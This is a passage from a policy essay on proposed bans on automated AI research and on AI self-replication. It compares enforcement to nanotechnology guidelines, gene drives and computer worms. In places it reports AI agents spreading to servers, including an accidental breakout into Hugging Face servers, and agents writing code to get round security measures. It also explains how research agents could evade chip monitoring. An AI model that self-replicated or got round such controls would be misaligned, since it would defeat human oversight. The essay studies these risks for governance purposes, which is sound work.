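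Bak-Coleman notes that the idea borrows from the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for a federal regulator, which avoids much of the problem. IFP similarly wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, to place its own staff inside developers, and would give the center a budget of at least $84 million a year. The draft Great American AI Act would instead make developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire licensed auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The auditors would check whether a company had met its transparency duties, so a ban would have to give them further powers.

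### Interviews and whistleblowers

An inspector who suspects that human approval is a formality can ask the people who approved the work to explain it. Bodkin and colleagues formalize this as a comprehension audit. Auditors pick an important piece of research, such as a change to the training method, and question the staff responsible for it, who have to answer without help from AI. At least one of them should thoroughly understand each part of the design, how the code behaves and how the work was done. They need only be familiar with the results, and nobody has to explain what happens inside the model, since the field as a whole can't.

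If the staff fail, work on that piece stops until they fix the problem. After repeated failures, the team loses its authority to release models. Some teams might well fail today. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of work done by models.

The audit tests oversight well but doesn't fully establish who ran the research. A team could let agents make every choice, study the agents' reports the night before and pass. That would be better than not understanding the work at all, but the loop would still have run without the team. Inspectors could also ask which alternatives the team rejected and why, then compare the answers with logs made during the research.

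Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has kept out of its records. SB-53 protects employees who report company activities they reasonably believe are catastrophically dangerous or illegal, and IFP supports a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would go further. A clear ban would make reporting easier, because employees would only have to recognise the banned research, not judge whether it could cause a catastrophe.

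Automation reduces the number of potential witnesses. A project that needs 200 researchers has 200 people who might object. If AI agents do the work and one person approves each new model, that person may be the only one who knows about the research, and would also be the one in trouble if it were discovered.

### Which parts of MIRI's plan concern research

MIRI's draft agreement has one set of checks for the scale of training and another for research. To limit training, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

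Research needs separate checks because better methods would eventually let developers get around the limits on training. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without approval. To detect forbidden research, governments would rely on intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

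Scher and colleagues point out that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research, so governments could keep track of them. This advantage shrinks as AI takes over the work. A handful of people with capable agents could do research that used to take a large team, and interviewing the remaining experts would not reveal it.

Monitoring chips would only partly make up for this. Inspectors would first establish whether chips are training new models or running existing ones, and agents doing research are existing models. An inspector who saw only that the chips were doing inference couldn't tell an agent designing a better training method from one answering customers' questions. Sixteen H100s, which would not have to be in a monitored facility, have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, enough to run a model with 500 billion parameters. Scher and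 colleagues, who wanted a halt before AI could substantially automate its own development, accept that after that point governments would need to control AI's use as well as its training, and that this would be more invasive.

### Secret projects and work moved abroad

Scher and colleagues name secret state-backed projects and countries outside the agreement as two of the main threats to it. A secret training centre would leave evidence in electricity use and chip purchases, though a small research group would leave much less. But methods that work on small models can fail on large ones, as happened at Anthropic, so a secret group would eventually need either a lot of chips or a partner that had them.

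A company could also move the work to a country without a ban. An agent in California can start an experiment on a rented server overseas in seconds, though the company's records at home might still include the instruction. If a foreign subsidiary ran the agents too, the records at home might contain no sign of the work until a better model arrived. A national ban should therefore cover anyone who directs or pays for a banned loop, wherever the chips are, and inspectors should ask where each new model came from.

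Such a rule would not bind foreign rivals. IFP thinks that the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce limits in the United States today without new technology, but that American companies could lose ground to Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

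For that reason, IFP wants the government and industry to develop ways for countries to check on one another, including a data centre built so that its use can be fully verified. It also wants American intelligence agencies to be able to monitor computing abroad without the host country's cooperation.

### Pressure on regulators

Inspectors also need a government that lets them report what they find. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* calls for national regulators with adequate independence from political decisions. A critique written for a red-teaming exercise on the plan concludes that such independence is unrealistic in China. Regulators there face pressure from the central government, local governments and companies, and officials tend to enforce AI rules selectively, in campaigns that follow political priorities.

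Local officials are a particular worry because their careers depend on growth and investment. During China's air pollution campaign of 2013–2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled air monitors and delayed enforcement to protect local industry. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Officials in a province with a successful AI company could protect it similarly, for example by delaying an inspection or helping to write the safety report.

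The critique suggests relying less on independence and more on competence and outside verification. Its model is China's civil nuclear industry, which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects alongside Chinese bodies that answer to the government. It also suggests offering equipment and training to local regulators, which would help them and let an international body see what was happening.

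The author adds that the United States and its leading developers may currently be a bigger obstacle than China, and American regulators would face pressure too. The nuclear inspection model would be hard to copy in either country, because inspectors can measure uranium themselves but would have to rely largely on a developer's own records to check its AI research.

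## Earlier restrictions on things that copy themselves

Before AI, people had already tried to restrict other technologies because of their ability to copy themselves. Nanotechnologists wrote rules for self-copying machines before anyone could build one. Geneticists agreed on precautions for genes that spread through wild animals, and since 1990, courts have punished people who wrote computer worms. The geneticists' precautions have largely held, but the laws against worms have not stopped people from releasing them.

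### Machines nobody could build

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", microscopic machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including more assemblers. If each took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one assembler would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. Drexler warned that replicators able to feed on living things could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). This danger became known as the "grey goo" problem.

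The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, held a workshop on such risks in 1999 and published guidelines in 2000. Their central rule was that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The guidelines allowed replicators that worked only in artificial conditions. For example, designers could make them depend on a fuel that doesn't exist in nature, send them their instructions by broadcast, or set a date for them to stop working. Some AI agents already have a similar limit, because they call a hosted model and stop working if the provider cuts them off.

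*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) defined the forbidden machine more exactly, as an "autonomous replicator" that contains both the machinery to build a device like itself and the instructions for doing so. This definition is useful to an inspector, who could check a design for both parts.

The guidelines were voluntary, and the 2006 version relied on companies and governments to score their own compliance from 0 to 5. Nobody is known to have broken the central rule, but the means to break it didn't exist. In 2005 a National Academies focus group was still asking, in *Build a Synthetic Self-Replicator*, how many copying errors a self-replicating nanomachine could tolerate. So the case provides little evidence about whether researchers would obey such a rule if they were able to break it.

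Developers might have given up little by obeying the restriction. In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that factories made of small, fixed tools would be simpler and more efficient than free-roaming assemblers. Such a factory could still make the parts for another factory, so production could grow quickly. Jacobstein compares a machine removed from such a factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket, because it would stop working. By contrast, AI developers have no equally good substitute for automated research.

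The fear of grey goo may have done more harm than the rule. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that it had drawn attention away from serious questions. In a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wrote that it had made molecular manufacturing "a taboo subject for a decade" in the United States. But many scientists doubted that assemblers would ever work, which probably also discouraged funders.

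The Foresight Institute's participants did not endorse a treaty. They warned that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. This worry is reasonable for something a few people could build in secret, but it is weaker when the work needs thousands of specialised chips, because the people who ignore a ban may not have them.

### How a gene drive spreads

Gene drives are a better test of restraint because researchers can build them. An animal has two copies of most genes and passes on one of them at random, so a new gene present in only one copy reaches about half of its offspring. A typical modern gene drive includes an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome at the same spot. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it, and the animal then passes the drive to nearly all its offspring (more than 90%, according to GeneBites' *Decoding Life*,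 2026).

Let p be the share of gene copies in a population that carry the drive, and let d be the chance that a parent with one copy passes it on. If the animals mate at random and the drive does them no harm, the share in the next generation is:

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)d

The first term comes from animals with two copies of the drive, which always pass it on, and the second from animals with one copy. For an ordinary gene, d is 0.5 and the formula reduces to p′ = p, so a rare gene stays rare. If d is 0.95, a drive that starts at 1% reaches 22% after five generations and 99% after ten. Mosquitoes can go through ten generations in about a year.

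A gene drive can spread even if it harms the animals that carry it. If carriers pass it to 95% of their offspring, instead of the usual half, its share grows 1.9-fold each generation while it is rare. If it also killed 30% of carriers before they could breed, its share would still grow 1.33-fold. Researchers could use this to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria, but a few escaped insects could also change a wild population.

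### Safeguards written by the researchers

In early 2015 two biologists in California, Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier, reported a gene drive in fruit flies made with the editing tool CRISPR. A few months later they joined Omar Akbari and more than 20 other researchers in proposing that laboratories combine several safeguards where possible. For instance, a laboratory could keep its insects behind sealed doors and use a tropical species that would die in the local climate.

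Another barrier is to split the drive by putting the cutting enzyme's gene and the gene researchers want to spread in different places in the genome. Only the second gene gets copied onto the matching chromosome. The enzyme's gene passes to half the offspring as usual, so it stays rare, and if it dies out, the other gene spreads more slowly. In a more elaborate design, the daisy-chain drive, each part helps the next one spread, but nothing helps the first. As the first part disappears, the second stops spreading, and so on down the chain.

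Self-limiting designs let researchers learn from a release without the change spreading through a whole species. Some are already in use, though without a gene drive. Since 2024, the British company Oxitec has been releasing male mosquitoes in Djibouti, and their daughters die before they can bite. *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* announces further research there by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine.

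The 2015 safeguards were also voluntary, but this time the technology they covered already existed. According to Target Malaria, a research consortium that develops modified mosquitoes, nobody has released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild. Technical difficulty explains part of that, but laboratories have had working drives for more than a decade, and none has tried one outdoors without permission.

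### The 2018 decision and the problem of consent

In November 2018 the countries in the UN Convention on Biological Diversity considered a ban on gene drives but chose to judge each project separately, as Grens reported in *No Ban on Gene Drives*. According to the campaign group SWISSAID, governments must first assess the risks thoroughly and seek the approval of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. The United States has some of the leading laboratories but has never joined the convention.

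People soon disagreed about what counts as approval. Target Malaria said that it could not get consent from everyone affected by a release. Moloo (2018), a critic of the project, replied that consent is needed for the same reason it is hard to get. This seems right for a gene drive that could spread across a continent, but if every resident had a veto, no release could go ahead.

A ban on unauthorised AI replication would face a milder version of the problem because, unlike with mosquitoes, it is possible to ask the owner of each new machine for permission.

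### Two decisions in 2025

A government can stop this kind of work quickly, as Burkina Faso did in 2025. Target Malaria had worked there since 2012. In July 2025 the national biosafety and environmental agencies approved a small release of modified male mosquitoes that did not carry a gene drive. An ethics committee and the villages involved had also agreed. The team released the mosquitoes on 11 August. A week later the authorities ordered the team to stop, and on 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended the whole project.

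The team complied, and the ministry sealed the buildings that held the mosquitoes and said it would destroy the remaining samples, APA News reported. A national coalition had campaigned against the release, but the decision to stop the project may have had more to do with politics than with biology. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) described the project as the latest non-governmental organisation to come under pressure from the country's military rulers.

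In October 2025, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which include governments and more than 1,000 non-governmental organisations, voted on a draft moratorium. IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025) opposed releasing modified wild organisms "capable of replication and transmission in natural ecosystems". It would have lasted until members voted to end it, and would have allowed research in closed laboratories.

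This wording has the same weakness as the Beijing statement's ban on AI systems "able to" copy themselves. Taken literally, it covers any modified wild animal that can breed, even if the modification would die out within a few generations, so it could have blocked the self-limiting designs that make a release safer.

IUCN's members narrowly rejected the moratorium on 15 October, a day after adopting a general policy on synthetic biology, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025). One member had argued that the moratorium contradicted the 2018 decision. Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology* puts the margin at one vote and reports that 88% supported the policy, which calls for case-by-case evaluation. IUCN can't bind governments, so a moratorium would have worked mainly by influencing them and funders.

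Support for gene drives has since grown in Tanzania. In June 2026, researchers at a national conference called them a promising tool for eliminating malaria, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026). A team in Tanzania has already engineered mosquitoes with genes that block the parasite, but left out the enzyme the genes would need to spread by themselves.

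### The price of waiting

In Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*, the mosquito biologist Fredros Okumu writes that malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024 and that Africa bore 95% of the burden. Nobody knows whether gene drives could prevent a tenth of those deaths, but if they could, each year of unnecessary delay would mean about 61,000 more deaths. Okumu wants African countries to test this through their own field research, though he acknowledges that modified mosquitoes might cross into countries that never consented.

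That figure shows why a moratorium needs some way to end. It is also a reason not to assume that delaying AI would be harmless, since both sponsors and opponents of the AI bans expect medical benefits from it. However, a ban on automated AI research would leave existing models in use, so it would delay only the benefits that depend on better ones.

### The Morris worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one to demonstrate weaknesses in computer security. It got into machines by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in common programs, including one that handled email.

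Morris didn't want the worm to slow machines down, so it checked whether a machine already had a copy. But an administrator could have kept it out by faking a "yes", so Morris programmed it to ignore that answer one time in seven. This was far too often, and copies piled up until machines stopped working. By a common estimate, the worm infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. A friend sent out instructions for removing it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

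A jury convicted Morris in 1990 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected his argument that the government had to prove he meant to cause damage. The court held that the law at the time required proof only that he intended the unauthorised access.

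Current American law and Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 punish people for unauthorised access or damage, whether or not the program they used copies itself. Legislators therefore did not have to define replication, and ordinary software that copies itself, such as a backup program, stayed legal.

These laws would already apply to someone who deliberately sent an AI agent into other people's computers. They are poorly suited to accidents. OpenAI's staff did not intend their agents to enter Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, so the rule in *Morris* would be hard to apply to them. The laws are also poorly suited to an agent that honestly rents a server for its copy, because it does not break into anyone's computer. A law against AI replication would be useful mainly in these two cases.

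Laws against hacking have put security researchers at legal risk, because they sometimes have to break into a system to show that it is unsafe. It was only in 2022 that the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. For the same reason, a law against AI replication would need a clear exception for testing.

### Why malicious worms continued

Writing a worm takes only a computer and some skill, so no supplier or funder can prevent it by refusing to help. Prosecuting whoever wrote it may also be impossible. In 2000 the ILOVEYOU worm spread around the world from the Philippines, where prosecutors had to drop the case against its suspected creator because the country had no suitable law.

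Governments also release worms, and a state that wants such a weapon is unlikely to prosecute the people who build it. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have made Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. NotPetya, which the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, caused about $10 billion of damage in 2017, according to a White House estimate.

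Prosecuting a worm's author doesn't stop the copies already spreading. The WannaCry worm appeared in May 2017, two months after Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it used, but many organisations hadn't installed the fix. A security researcher slowed the worm by luck, by registering a web address that its code tried to contact. The code shut down if it got a reply from that address.

Better defences have probably done more than criminal law to limit computer worms. Default firewalls and automatic updates leave a worm with fewer machines to infect. Jacobstein expected the same of nanotechnology, and compared people who might abuse replicators to internet virus writers. He proposed combining law and education with safe designs and active defences.

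### When restraint held

Restraint has worked best when few people could build something that copies itself and they had little to gain by releasing it without permission. The two AI bans differ in both respects.

| | Gene-drive mosquitoes | Computer worms | AI agents that copy themselves | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can build or run it | Specialist laboratories | Anyone with some skill | Anyone with open weights and enough computing | At the frontier, a few large companies |
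| Who gains by ignoring the rules | Hardly anyone | Criminals and some states | Criminals and some states | The companies themselves |
| What an authority can seize | Insects and buildings | Little, once the worm is out | Some of the machines | Data centres |
| Whether people can undo a breach | Perhaps not | Usually, machine by machine | Only by finding every copy | Largely, by stopping the work, unless the results have leaked |

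A ban on AI replication would probably work on companies but not on criminals, much like the laws on computer worms. It would still have some value, because frontier developers have the most capable models and the largest known breakout began at one of these companies.

A ban on automated research would probably be easier to enforce, since a government could close a data centre as Burkina Faso sealed its insect laboratories. The difficulty is that companies already have money at stake. Gantz, Bier and their colleagues proposed their safeguards within months of the first CRISPR drive in fruit flies, before any company's income depended on releasing one. Frontier AI developers already rely on AI for much of their research, and each expects its rivals to continue.

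The Foresight Institute also cites an older model from genetics. In the 1970s the US National Institutes of Health wrote guidelines for moving genes between species. Laboratories it funded had to follow them, and many privately funded ones also submitted their plans for review. The agency relaxed the rules over the years as experiments turned out safer than scientists had feared. AI developers could accept a similar arrangement, in which restrictions loosen as evidence of safety accumulates. That evidence would be harder to gather, though, because a self-improvement loop that behaves well with small models may not behave well with large ones.

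### Where the comparison with AI fails

A gene drive spreads by one mechanism, which researchers know before they release it, though natural selection can alter it. An AI agent, by contrast, can read about a new security measure and write a program to get round it. The agents in Palisade's tests had to find a way into each server and fix problems as they arose, so a defender can't assume that the next copy will spread the same way as the last.

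AI is easier to control than gene drives in one respect, because violations can sometimes be reversed. A single release of a self-sustaining gene drive could be permanent, so even one breach might defeat a ban. A developer caught running a forbidden AI research loop can stop it, and a regulator can lock away the resulting model if nobody has copied it. A ban on automated research could therefore still work after a few violations if inspectors caught them early.

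The Foresight rule is the hardest to transfer to AI. It relied on replicators needing special fuel or instructions that a factory would supply and the natural world would not. The world outside an AI laboratory, however, is full of computers that can run software from anyone. Jacobstein's definition fails for the same reason, because an agent carries its instructions but can use machinery it finds elsewhere. To create a dependence like the one on special fuel, a regulator would have to control the chips that models run on. That may be feasible for the largest models, but much less so for models small enough to run on a household device.
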